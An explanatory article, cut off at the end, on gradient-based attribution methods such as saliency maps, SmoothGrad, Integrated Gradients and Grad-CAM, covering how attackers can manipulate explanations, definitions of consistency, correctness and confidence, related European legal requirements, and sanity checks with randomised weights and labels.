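# Consistency, correctness and confidence of gradient-based explanations under attack

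## What gradient-based explanations compute and how an attacker can reach them

Gradient-based explanation methods estimate which parts of an input mattered to a neural network's prediction. They use derivatives to measure how the network's output responds to a small change in each input feature, such as a pixel of an image, a word of a text or a property of a file. The result is an attribution, a list with one score per feature. When the features are pixels, people usually draw the attribution over the image as a saliency map. Developers use attributions to debug models, auditors use them to check models, and a doctor or security analyst may receive one as the reason for a prediction.

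An attacker can target the explanation itself. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) surveys more than 50 papers on manipulating explanations and defending against such manipulation. An explanation may shift when nothing relevant has changed, misreport what the model uses, or be presented with more certainty than is justified. How far each of these concerns applies depends on what the explanation method computes.

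### Scores, probabilities and slopes

A classifier takes an input $x$, which is a list of $d$ numbers, and computes a raw score $S_c(x)$ for each class $c$. Practitioners call these raw scores logits, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. To get probabilities, most networks pass the logits through the softmax function:

$$P_c(x) = \frac{e^{S_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{S_k(x)}}$$

With two classes, logits of 2 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. Logits of 7 and 5 give the same probabilities, because only the difference between the logits matters. Explaining a logit can therefore give a different result from explaining a probability. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Not Just A Black Box* that a feature which raises every logit equally has no effect on the probabilities, though it adds to the logit of the predicted class. A probability can also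 rise only because the other classes' scores fell. For that reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used raw scores in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* when they generated images typical of a class.

The gradient of $S_c$ at $x$ is the list of its partial derivatives $\partial S_c/\partial x_i$, one per feature. Backpropagation, the procedure that also trains the network, delivers all of them in a single backward pass. Simonyan and colleagues turned the gradient into a saliency map by taking its size at each pixel and ignoring the sign:

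$$A_i(x) = \left|\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Their reasoning starts from a linear model, where the gradient is the list of weights and a large weight marks an influential feature. A deep network is far from linear, but near any one image a linear function approximates it, and the gradient gives the weights of that approximation.

Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the value of the feature, $x_i \cdot \partial S_c/\partial x_i$. This is a first-order estimate of how much the class score would drop if the feature were set to zero, and in a linear model it is exactly the feature's contribution to the score. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) noted in *SmoothGrad* that a pixel whose value is 0 always gets an attribution of 0. If the image format encodes black as 0, a black ball on a white background can never show up in the map, however much the classifier relies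 on it.

Their own method, SmoothGrad, deals with the noisy look of raw saliency maps. Smilkov and colleagues shifted an image by an amount too small for a person to notice. The network classified it correctly the whole way, yet the partial derivatives for a single pixel swung sharply. So they averaged the gradient over $n$ copies of the input, each with fresh random noise $\epsilon_j$ of standard deviation $\sigma$:

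$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\partial S_c(x+\epsilon_j)}{\partial x_i}$$

Noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range looked best to them, and beyond 50 copies they saw little further change. They judged by eye, since no one had a true map to compare with. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, add a useful piece of mathematics: with enough copies, the signed average is exactly the gradient of a blurred version of the model. The smoother picture thus belongs to a slightly different function from the one that made the prediction. (Averaging absolute values, as some implementations do, breaks even that link.)

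### When the slope is zero

Averaging gradients over close neighbours barely changes the result where the function is flat for some distance. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates the problem with a one-feature network, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. The ReLU, or rectified linear unit, returns its argument when that is positive and 0 otherwise. The function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays at 1. At $x=2$, the gradient and gradient times input are both 0, even though the output is 1 higher than at $x=0$. Researchers call this problem saturation.

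Integrated Gradients, the remedy Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, compares the input with a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of any signal, such as a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from baseline to input and multiplies by the distance each feature has travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

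In the example, with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The average slope is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1. Completeness, the rule that the attributions add up to the difference in output between input and baseline, gives the same result without the integral, $\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = S_c(x) - S_c(x')$. Here the difference is $f(2)-f(0)=1$, and because there is only one feature, its attribution is 1.

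| $x$ | $f(x)$ | Gradient | Gradient times input | SmoothGrad, $\sigma=1$ | Integrated Gradients from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 1.01 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 1 |

Both answers at $x=2$ are correct. The 0 means that a small change in $x$ at that point does not change the output. The 1 means that moving $x$ from 0 to 2 accounts for the whole rise in the output. It is wrong to read the 0 as "the model does not use this feature".

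The middle rows are more relevant to an attacker. As the input goes from 0.99 to 1.01, the output hardly changes, but the gradient falls from 1 to 0. A large ReLU network has many such kinks, so an attacker doesn't have to create them. The Integrated Gradients attribution changes smoothly across this kink.

Integrated gradients attributions depend on the baseline, as Sarpong and Commey show with the function $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1). From baseline (0, 0), each feature gets ½. From baseline (1, 0), the first feature gets 0 and the second gets 1. Completeness holds in both cases because it fixes only the sum of the attributions. Integrating along a curved path would also preserve the sum but could change how it is split between the features. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the straight line is the natural choice because it is the only path that treats interchangeable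 features alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it supplies four replacements with different assumptions. The method also takes more computation than a plain gradient, typically 20 to 300 gradient evaluations per explanation.

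### Coarser maps and layer-by-layer methods

Grad-CAM works only on convolutional networks, the usual design for images, and answers a rougher question: in which region of the picture is the evidence for class $c$? Selvaraju, Das and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the gradient with respect to the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. That layer consists of feature maps $A^k$, small grids that each record where some learned pattern occurs. Averaging the gradient over the $Z$ positions of a grid gives the map a weight, and the explanation is the weighted sum of the maps with negative values cut off:

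$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

The cut-off keeps only regions that support the class, since negative values probably belong to other objects in the image. On the VGG network, a common image classifier of the time, the result is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which is then stretched to the size of the image. The resulting map can separate a cat from a dog but cannot show the cat's stripes.

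Two further methods pass a quantity backwards through the network using rules that replace the ordinary derivative. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduces layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back layer by layer while keeping the total constant. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) introduces DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input and shares out the difference, so it can register a feature whose gradient is zero. Sundararajan and colleagues object that both methods can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. Sarpong and Commey, however, list the standard rules of both as free of this problem,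 so the question remains unsettled in the literature.

### What an attacker can change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. The attacker and the person seeking an explanation start from the same information. Simonyan and colleagues describe a saliency map as marking the pixels that need to change least to affect the score most, and these are also good pixels for an attacker to alter.

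The most common attacks on explanations alter the input so that the predicted class stays the same but the attribution changes greatly. Other attacks change the prediction while keeping the attribution similar in appearance, or change both. An attacker can change one without the other because the prediction depends on which score is highest, while the attribution depends on slopes, and two functions with nearly equal values can have very different slopes. For example, adding $0.01\sin(1000x)$ to any function of $x$ changes its value by at most 0.01 but its slope by as much as 10.

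Attackers differ in what they can change. Someone who submits an image or a file can change only the input, and must keep the change small or, for software, keep the program working. Someone involved in training can change the model by adjusting its weights or adding doctored examples to the training data. Baniecki and Biecek include backdoors in this second group. A backdoored model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger pattern known to the attacker. A company under audit may control the whole system without breaking into anything, because it trains the model, chooses the explanation method and the baseline, and produces the report that the auditor reads.

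Knowledge is a separate matter from reach. A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute any gradient, including the gradient of the explanation itself. A black-box attacker sees only outputs. The distinction applies to all of the positions above:

- A person submitting files may have a leaked copy of the detector, or only its verdicts.
- A contractor who fine-tunes the model has its weights, whereas someone who poisons a public dataset may never see them.
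- The owner of a system normally knows everything about it, but a firm that resells another company's model through an interface sees only outputs and still controls what its customers read.

Some services return an explanation with each prediction. If that explanation is the plain gradient, the service gives a black-box attacker part of what a white-box attacker would compute. Access also affects how much a successful attack proves. A successful white-box attack shows that a damaging input exists, but not whether an outsider could find one.

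Malware detection shows why an attacker would want to manipulate explanations. Suppose a detector gives a file a 0.97 probability of being malicious, and its report lists the features with the highest scores: the file encrypts documents, deletes backups and contacts an unfamiliar server. An analyst with a few hundred alerts that day uses the list to decide which to pursue and what to block. An attacker who cannot get the file past the detector might still make the list show a common installer library and a standard font instead. The analyst then sees no evidence for the alarm and closes it as false. If the attacker can get the file past the detector, an explanation resembling those of harmless files gives the analyst one less reason to examine it further.

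### Measuring how far an explanation moved

To report the effect of an attack, researchers need a number for the difference between two attributions. Take five features before and after some change to the input:

| Feature | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Score after | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Top-k overlap is the share of the $k$ highest-scored features that the two attributions have in common. The top-3 sets here are {a, b, c} and {a, d, e}, so the overlap is one third. This approximates how similar the attributions look to an analyst who reads only the first few lines of a report. The measure ignores the order within the top $k$ and everything below it. It also depends on the choice of $k$, and with $k=1$ the overlap in this example is perfect. On images it can be too strict, because a highlight shifted by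 one pixel counts as a miss. Some overlap also occurs by chance, since two random rankings of $d$ features share $k/d$ of their top $k$ on average. That is 2 per cent for the top 1,000 of 50,000 pixels, but 60 per cent for the top three of five features.

Rank correlation uses the whole ordering. Spearman's version, for $d$ features without ties, is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i \delta_i^2}{d(d^2-1)},$$

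where $\delta_i$ is the number of places feature $i$ has moved. It runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one, and in the example it is 0.2. Selvaraju and colleagues used rank correlation to compare saliency maps with occlusion maps, which record how the score changes when something covers a patch of the image. The measure is blind to size. Thousands of background pixels with scores near zero can trade places and drag the correlation down, though no reader would see any difference.

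Mean squared error does take size into account, because it averages the squared differences between scores. Here it is 0.008. Whether that is large depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying them all by ten raises the error to 0.8 but leaves the overlap and the rank correlation unchanged. Many tiny shifts can also produce the same error as one large shift.

Structural similarity, a measure from image processing, compares two maps $u$ and $v$ window by window on brightness, contrast and pattern:

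$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_u\mu_v + C_1)(2\sigma_{uv}+C_2)}{(\mu_u^2+\mu_v^2+C_1)(\sigma_u^2+\sigma_v^2+C_2)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean in a window, $\sigma^2$ the variance, $\sigma_{uv}$ the covariance, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical maps score 1. Of the four measures, this one best reflects how similar two pictures look, but a large empty background can keep the average high even when the one highlighted region moves. The measure is meaningless for a list of file properties, because the entries have no neighbours.

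How the maps are prepared affects all of these numbers. Taking absolute values makes two attributions that differ only in sign identical. Capping outliers, which Smilkov and colleagues do at the 99th percentile to keep maps from turning almost black, shrinks the squared error. The choice of method matters even more. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which Krishna and colleagues found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction, with no attacker involved. A low correlation is therefore evidence of an attack's effect only when both attributions come from the same method with the same settings.

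## What consistency, correctness and confidence mean

A rank correlation or a top-k overlap measures how much an explanation changes, but not whether the change is a failure. Kuppa and Le-Khac (2020), in *Black Box Attacks on Explainable Artificial Intelligence(XAI) methods in Cyber Security*, named three properties that an attack can put at risk: consistency, correctness and confidence. They wrote about security analysts, who need more from a detector than a yes or a no. They argued that earlier researchers had improved explanation methods, defined quality measures for them and attacked them with full knowledge of the model, but that nobody had worked out which security properties matter in this field or what a black-box attacker could do. Kuppa and Le-Khac designed a black-box attack to examine the three properties. Kuppa's doctoral thesis, *Adversarial AI models for Cyber Security* (2022),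 later treated explanations as one attack surface among several in a machine learning system.

A security property has to hold in the worst case. Suppose an attribution keeps the same top five features under 999 out of 1,000 random small changes to a file. It is very stable on average, but an attacker who can search through the changes needs only the one that alters the top five. A claim of security therefore has to state what the attacker can change, by how much, and with what knowledge of the model.

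The abstract of the 2020 paper names the three properties without defining them, and later summaries don't clarify them. *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) lists them as "consistency, accuracy, and confidence", but it's unclear whether "accuracy" refers to the explanation or the classifier. Other researchers have defined the same terms in detail, though not always in the same way.

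### Competing vocabularies

One of the best-known lists is Co-12, which Nauta and colleagues published in 2023. It has twelve properties whose names all begin with "co". Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024), in *How should AI decisions be explained?*, restate all twelve, and five of them matter here:

- Correctness is the extent to which an explanation conforms to the model.
- Completeness is how much of the model or the prediction the explanation captures.
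- Consistency means that identical inputs get identical explanations.
- Continuity means that small changes in the input or output lead to only small changes in the explanation.
- Confidence can mean either the model's certainty about its prediction, shown as part of the explanation, or the certainty that the explanation itself is correct.

A plain gradient is consistent under the Co-12 definition because the same network and image always give the same derivatives. SmoothGrad is consistent only if the software reuses the same random noise. Consistency does not protect against someone who alters the image, because that attack threatens a different property, which Co-12 calls continuity.

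Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) keep this distinction in a larger review, *Unifying VXAI*, which collects measures of explanation quality that need no human test subjects. They reviewed 1,459 papers, selected the 362 that introduced a measure or a variant of one, and merged the measures into 41 groups. They then sorted the groups by seven desiderata, or desirable qualities: parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency.

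Consistency again means determinism. Some earlier frameworks also expected different models trained on the same data to receive the same explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues left that out because two models can reach the same prediction for different reasons. Continuity in their scheme covers both harmless variation and deliberate manipulation, whether of the input or of the model. The *Categorization Scheme*, the review's online companion from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), explains that the team avoided "stability" and "robustness" because readers might confuse them with model robustness.

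Fidelity combines correctness and completeness. A heatmap that highlights only one of the two regions a model relies on is correct about that region but incomplete, so it misrepresents the model. Dembinsky and colleagues concluded that nobody can usefully measure the two separately. They explicitly excluded confidence from the seven desiderata.

| Meaning | Co-12 | VXAI review | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
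| Small input changes lead to small changes in the attribution | Continuity | Continuity | Stability, robustness |
| Identical inputs get identical attributions | Consistency | Consistency | Determinism |
| The attribution reflects what the model uses | Correctness | Fidelity, which includes completeness | Faithfulness, truthfulness |
| The explanation states its own certainty accurately | Confidence, in one of its two senses | Excluded | Uncertainty |

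Researchers have given these qualities very unequal attention. Of the 41 groups, 18 measure fidelity directly and 3 measure it partly, while only 2 measure consistency. The number for fidelity is large partly because the field has no generally accepted way to quantify it. Few measures of any kind have a threshold for what counts as a good explanation.

### Working definitions

Kuppa and Le-Khac's three words remain usable if each has a single meaning:

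- Consistency means that the attribution changes little under any allowed small change of the input that leaves the predicted class the same. This is close to what Co-12 calls continuity. The word "any" makes it a security property.
- Correctness means that the attribution reflects what the model actually uses for the prediction.
- Confidence means that the explanation states how certain it is, and that this statement is accurate.

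These are not Kuppa and Le-Khac's own definitions. Repeatability on an identical input is a separate property, more clearly called "determinism."

An explanation is correct if it reflects how the model works, even when the model is wrong about the world. Dembinsky and colleagues give the example of two heatmaps for a picture that a network has classified as a bird. If a map highlights the branch the bird is sitting on, either the network relies on branches and the map has exposed a flaw, or the network relies on the bird and the map is wrong. The viewer cannot tell which is true from the picture alone. A map that highlights the bird is no easier to judge, since a faulty explanation of a faulty model can look just as sensible as a correct explanation of a good one.

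Agreement with human judgement is weak evidence of correctness. The group of measures with the most references in the review (119) compares explanations with a supposed ground truth, sometimes using regions that people have marked as important. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that such comparisons tend to measure plausibility, and that a truthful explanation of an implausible model will score badly.

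Correctness also depends on what an explanation's scores are taken to mean, so a test of correctness has to define that meaning first. In the earlier saturation example, the gradient of 0 correctly described the effect of small changes at that point, but it would be wrong to read it as a sign that the model ignores the feature.

Confidence here refers to the certainty of the scores in an explanation, which is separate from the probability that a detector gives to its verdict. A detector may give the class "malicious" a probability of 0.97 even if the reasons listed for that verdict are wrong. An explanation might give a 90 per cent interval for a feature's score, such as 0.3 to 0.5. Across many such intervals, about nine in ten should contain the right value. This is harder to achieve as a security requirement, because the intervals must also remain reliable on inputs that an attacker has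 chosen.

### Consistency as a limit on change

Of the three properties, consistency is the easiest to write down exactly. Noppel and Wressnegger (2024), in *SoK*, a survey whose title stands for "systematization of knowledge", build definitions of this kind from two parts. Restrictions select the pairs of inputs that the definition covers, and a constraint limits how far the explanations of each pair may differ. Let $F(x)$ be the predicted class, $A(x)$ the attribution and $D$ a distance between attributions. The working definition of consistency then becomes

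$$\|x-\tilde{x}\| \le \delta \ \text{ and } \ F(x)=F(\tilde{x}) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad D\big(A(x),A(\tilde{x})\big) \le \varepsilon$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is the altered input, $\delta$ is the largest change the attacker may make, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference in the explanation that the user will tolerate. Noppel and Wressnegger also allow a common rescaling of the scores before the comparison, which the formula omits. An attack succeeds if the attacker finds one $\tilde{x}$ that meets both conditions on the left and breaks the limit on the right. DFKI lists Kuppa and Le-Khac among the researchers who report success rates against thresholds fixed in advance.

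The restriction to a single class is there because, if a small change turns the prediction from "dog" to "cat", the explanation is for a different prediction and the user should expect it to change.

A second constraint limits the rate of change. An attribution is Lipschitz continuous with constant $K$ if

$$D\big(A(x),A(\tilde{x})\big) \le K\,\|x-\tilde{x}\|$$

Within a radius $\delta$, the distance on the right is at most $\delta$, so the attribution can differ by at most $K\delta$. With $K=3$ and $\delta=0.1$, the limit is 0.3, and for an altered input 0.01 away it is 0.03. The Lipschitz bound therefore implies the fixed limit for every $\varepsilon \ge K\delta$. In Lemma 2 of Noppel and Wressnegger the inequality is reversed, as $\varepsilon \le K\delta$, but their proof has it right. The reversed condition would allow $\varepsilon=0.2$, but an attribution that changes at the full permitted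 rate violates that limit because it differs by 0.3 at the edge of the radius.

An explanation can satisfy the fixed limit without satisfying the Lipschitz bound. In the one-feature network from the saturation example, $f(x) = 1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, the gradient drops from 1 to 0 as $x$ passes 1. It differs by at most 1 between any two inputs, so it satisfies the fixed limit with $\varepsilon=1$. But it changes at a rate of 50 per unit of input between 0.99 and 1.01, and 5,000 between 0.9999 and 1.0001. The rate grows without limit as the two inputs approach 1 from either side, so no finite $K$ satisfies the Lipschitz bound. The Integrated Gradients attribution from baseline 0 equals $f(x)$ in this network, so it satisfies the bound with $K=1$.

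#### A hierarchy of requirements

Noppel and Wressnegger define twelve requirements, ordered from strict to weak, by combining four sets of input pairs with three conditions on their explanations. A requirement may cover all pairs of inputs, only nearby pairs, only pairs with the same class, or only nearby pairs with the same class. For the pairs it covers, the explanations must be identical, differ by no more than a fixed limit, or satisfy a Lipschitz bound. Covering more pairs makes a requirement stricter.

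They dismiss three of the twelve as too strict to be useful. One requires the same explanation for every input. Another sets a small fixed limit on how much explanations can differ across all inputs, which would make them all similar. The third requires the same explanation for every input in a class, so a user could learn nothing about the individual case.

The remaining differences have caused confusion in the literature. According to Noppel and Wressnegger, Wang and colleagues use "attributional robustness" for a Lipschitz bound, while Ivankay and colleagues use it for a fixed limit on nearby inputs of the same class. The plain gradient of the one-feature network meets a fixed limit of 1 but fails every Lipschitz bound, so it could be called attributionally robust under the second definition but not under the first.

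If a Lipschitz bound holds for all pairs of inputs within $\delta$ of each other, and the input space contains the straight line between any two inputs, the bound also holds for distant pairs. For example, with $K=3$ and $\delta=0.1$, steps of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05 connect two inputs that are 0.25 apart. The attribution can change by at most 0.3, 0.3 and 0.15 over these steps, so the total change is at most 0.75, which equals $3 \times 0.25$.

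This argument fails if the definition covers only pairs of the same class, because the line between two "dog" images may pass through a region where the model predicts "cat". It also fails for features without intermediate values. For example, an Android app either requests access to text messages or it doesn't, so the result doesn't apply to a malware detector built on such features.

Guarantees also differ in how many inputs they cover. Consistency around one input compares that input with all its allowed alterations, while general consistency extends the guarantee to every input. Proofs and certificates often establish consistency around one input. Noppel and Wressnegger show that general consistency does not easily follow, because a radius that suits one input may not suit another.

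#### The choice of distance

All of these definitions depend on $D$. *Training for Stable Explanation for Free* (2022) shows a pair of manipulated saliency maps in which the one numerically closer to the original has lost more of its top features. Four features are enough to reproduce the effect:

| | a | b | c | d | Euclidean distance from original | Top-2 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
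| Original | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.20 | – | – |
| Version 1 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Version 2 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 1 |

With a Euclidean limit of 0.15, version 1 counts as consistent, although an analyst who reads only the top two features would see neither of the original top two. Version 2 counts as a failure, although its top two features are the original ones in the same order. In the experiments of *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, attacks on the ranking manipulated explanations more effectively than attacks on the numerical distance. A defence with a guarantee under one measure may therefore not protect the user under another.

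Many researchers prefer ranks or top-k overlap for this reason. But two different attributions can have the same top features, which gives them a distance of zero, and Noppel and Wressnegger caution that such measures may lack properties their results rely on.

### Three types of attack

An attacker can try to alter or preserve the prediction, and can do the same with the explanation. Preserving both is no attack, so Noppel and Wressnegger distinguish three types:

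| Attack | Prediction | Explanation | Property mainly under threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-preserving | Stays the same | Changes | Consistency |
| Explanation-preserving | Changes | Stays the same | Correctness |
| Dual | Changes | Changes | Correctness |

The last column follows from the working definitions. A prediction-preserving attack on an input directly violates consistency, because the explanation changes while the class stays the same and the input stays nearly the same. The explanation need not be incorrect, though. If the method reports the gradient, the new attribution is still the true gradient at the altered input. If the attacker has changed the model instead, the explanation may also be incorrect, because the altered model's gradients may hide what the model uses.

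An explanation-preserving attack changes a model's prediction while keeping the explanation similar. For example, it could make a road sign classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit sign while the saliency map still highlights the same part of the sign. A reviewer who looks at the map sees nothing unusual. The map may not reflect what produced the new prediction, which is a problem of correctness. The attack doesn't breach consistency, because the predicted class has changed.

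In a dual attack, the attacker changes the prediction and also steers the explanation. A malicious file might be classified as harmless, with an explanation that lists innocent features. Consistency under the same-class restriction does not protect against this. In their 2020 attack, Kuppa and Le-Khac aimed both to fool the classifier and manipulate the explanation together, and to manipulate the explanation alone.

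Confidence has no separate row because any of the three attacks can damage it. If the explanation changes or misleads and the system still reports a narrow error range for it, the stated certainty is false.

Attacks that alter the explanation also differ in how specific their goal is. An untargeted attack moves the explanation as far as possible from the original, for example by pushing the top features out of the top $k$. A targeted attack aims for one fixed explanation. A semi-targeted attack falls between these and derives a separate goal from each input, such as an inverted map in which the important regions look unimportant. Some goals may be impossible to reach, and Noppel and Wressnegger give the example of a map in which every score is zero. For Integrated Gradients, completeness rules out this map whenever the model's outputs for the input and the baseline differ, since the scores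 must add up to that difference.

No single requirement defends against all three types of attack. To defend against a prediction-preserving attack, it is enough to limit how much the explanation can change between nearby inputs of the same class. To defend against a dual attack, the defender has to extend this limit to inputs whose class has changed. But this keeps the explanation steady while the prediction changes, which is what an explanation-preserving attacker wants. The defender could instead require the explanation to change visibly whenever the class changes, but Noppel and Wressnegger point out that this helps an untargeted dual attacker, who wants to change both the prediction and the explanation. They leave open how far these requirements conflict in general.

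### How each property can fail without the others

A method can achieve perfect consistency by ignoring the model. Suppose it gives the first feature a score of 1 and every other feature a score of 0, whatever the input. An attacker cannot change this explanation by altering the input, and the method satisfies all twelve requirements. Yet the explanation is completely wrong for a model that uses only the second feature. A stability score alone therefore cannot show that an explanation is good.

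Correctness without consistency is just as possible. Suppose a class score is a straight line plus the tiny sine wave from the earlier example:

$$f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x), \qquad f'(x) = 1 + 10\cos(1000x)$$

At $x=0$ the gradient is 11. At $x \approx 0.003$ it is −9, although the score has risen by only about 0.003. Both gradients exactly describe the local effect of a small change, but neither shows whether the feature counts for or against the class.

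SmoothGrad stabilises the result: with noise of standard deviation 0.01, the expected average slope is almost exactly 1 at every input, which fairly describes the overall trend. But this slope describes a blurred version of the model, so using it is legitimate only if the user knows that. Where the model itself behaves erratically, a faithful explanation of its local behaviour must be erratic too. Instability found in a test may therefore come from a weakness of the model, in which case replacing the explanation method would only hide it.

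The same function shows how confidence can fail on its own. The slopes at the noisy copies have a standard deviation of about 7, so an average over 50 copies has a standard error of about 1. Suppose the software reports "1.00 ± 0.01" for one run. The score is correct, but the error range is too narrow by a factor of about a hundred. Another run might give 1.8 with an accurate standard error of 1.0. That score is well off, but the user can judge from the standard error how far to trust it. Even an accurate standard error measures only the randomness of the noise, not whether an average slope is the right thing to report.

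### What European law requires

The three properties also differ in legal importance. Fresz and colleagues, a team of computer scientists and lawyers, examined several areas of European and German law as it stood in early 2024 to determine which of the Co-12 properties each would require. They concluded that current methods do not fully meet the requirements, and identified correctness, confidence estimates and the lack of methods that explain a whole model as particular problems.

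Fresz and colleagues describe four situations. In the first, a company director relies on a model's recommendation. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in its 2011 ISION judgment that directors who lack expertise may rely on an outside expert if the expert is independent, qualified and has all the relevant information, and if the directors carefully check the advice for plausibility. Fresz and colleagues apply the same test to a model. A director cannot check a recommendation with an explanation that does not match the model. Since no current method guarantees a match, the director also needs to know how far to trust the explanation.

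In the second situation, people want to contest an automated decision, such as the refusal of a loan. Fresz and colleagues argue that the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, gives them a right to an explanation, but other legal scholars have disputed this reading. The last two situations concern defective products. A manufacturer or seller wants to show, as far as possible, that a model has no defects, and a buyer wants to prove what caused a defect.

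| Situation | Correctness | Identical result for identical input | Small changes for small input changes | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director checks a recommendation | Required, with a substitute | Required | – | In the prediction and the explanation |
| Person contests a decision | Required, with a substitute | Required | – | In the prediction and the explanation |
| Seller looks for defects | Required, with a substitute | – | – | In the prediction |
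| Buyer proves the cause of a defect | Required | – | – | In the prediction |

Fresz and colleagues accept agreement between several explanation methods as a substitute for correctness, because proof of correctness is rarely available. They admit that methods can agree and still be wrong. The substitute is also fragile in practice, because methods often disagree even without an attacker, as the low rank correlations between them showed, and there is no established way to resolve such a conflict. Agreement is even weaker evidence when there is an attacker, since manipulations carry over to some extent between methods of the same family, according to Noppel and Wressnegger. Agreement between two gradient-based methods is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two methods that work on different principles. Fresz and colleagues allow no substitute for correctness for the buyer, who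 may be accusing someone of causing harm.

When explanations are given to the public, confidence estimates can help an outsider work out whether a particular person's data was in the training set. Fresz and colleagues therefore suggest measures such as limiting the number of explanations a user may request.

None of the four situations requires stability under small input changes, the property that most attacks on explanations exploit. Fresz and colleagues consider stability unnecessary in a search for defects unless someone wants to generalise from one explanation to nearby cases. That is reasonable for an engineer who can run a method many times and follow up anything suspicious, but less convincing for a loan applicant or a director, who may see only one explanation, provided by a party with an interest in how it looks.

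## Randomised networks and shifted inputs as tests of correctness

All four of those legal situations require correctness, but researchers rarely have a true attribution to compare an explanation with. They can instead change something whose effect they know in advance. If they replace a network's learned weights with random numbers, a correct explanation should change. If they alter a network and its inputs so that the outputs stay the same, the explanation should arguably stay the same too. Neither experiment involves an attacker, and Dembinsky and colleagues class both as tests of fidelity.

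### Random weights and random labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, randomised the weights of Inception v3, a large image classifier trained on ImageNet. They also randomised two small networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). In the main version, they started at the output layer and worked down, in 17 steps for Inception v3, and compared the saliency map with the original after each step. In another version, they randomised only one layer.

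They compared the maps by rank correlation, both with signs and with absolute values, and by structural similarity. They also correlated the maps' histograms of gradients, which summarise edge directions in an image.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's weights were randomised. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values as it passes back through each ReLU, hardly changed even when no learned weight remained. Neither did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. Adebayo and colleagues liken these two methods to an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image without using any model. The result for Grad-CAM depends partly on the measure, however. By structural similarity on Inception v3, its maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of Guided Backpropagation.

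Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird was still visible after several steps, and the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high. With signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. A linear model with ten pixels reproduces the effect. Six pixels are black (value 0) and four are white (value 1), so gradient times input gives these scores:

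| | Six black pixels | White 1 | White 2 | White 3 | White 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned weights | 0 | 2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| Random weights | 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 | −2 |

The rank correlation between the rows is 0 for signed scores and 0.88 for their absolute values. Black pixels score 0 whatever the weights are, so a map of absolute values shows the white shape in both cases.

For the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels of the two small datasets and trained networks to more than 95 per cent accuracy on the shuffled data. Such a network has memorised its training examples and does no better than guessing on new images. They then compared its explanations for a set of test images with those of a network trained on the true labels. The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided Backpropagation changed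 visibly but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input changed mainly in sign, and the digit remained easy to recognise.

If a saliency map for a CT scan stays the same after the network is trained on random diagnoses, the map cannot explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis. Maps from networks trained on real and random labels can still resemble each other somewhat without being wrong, because a network that memorises random labels for images of digits still has to use the digits' pixels.

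### A constant added to every input

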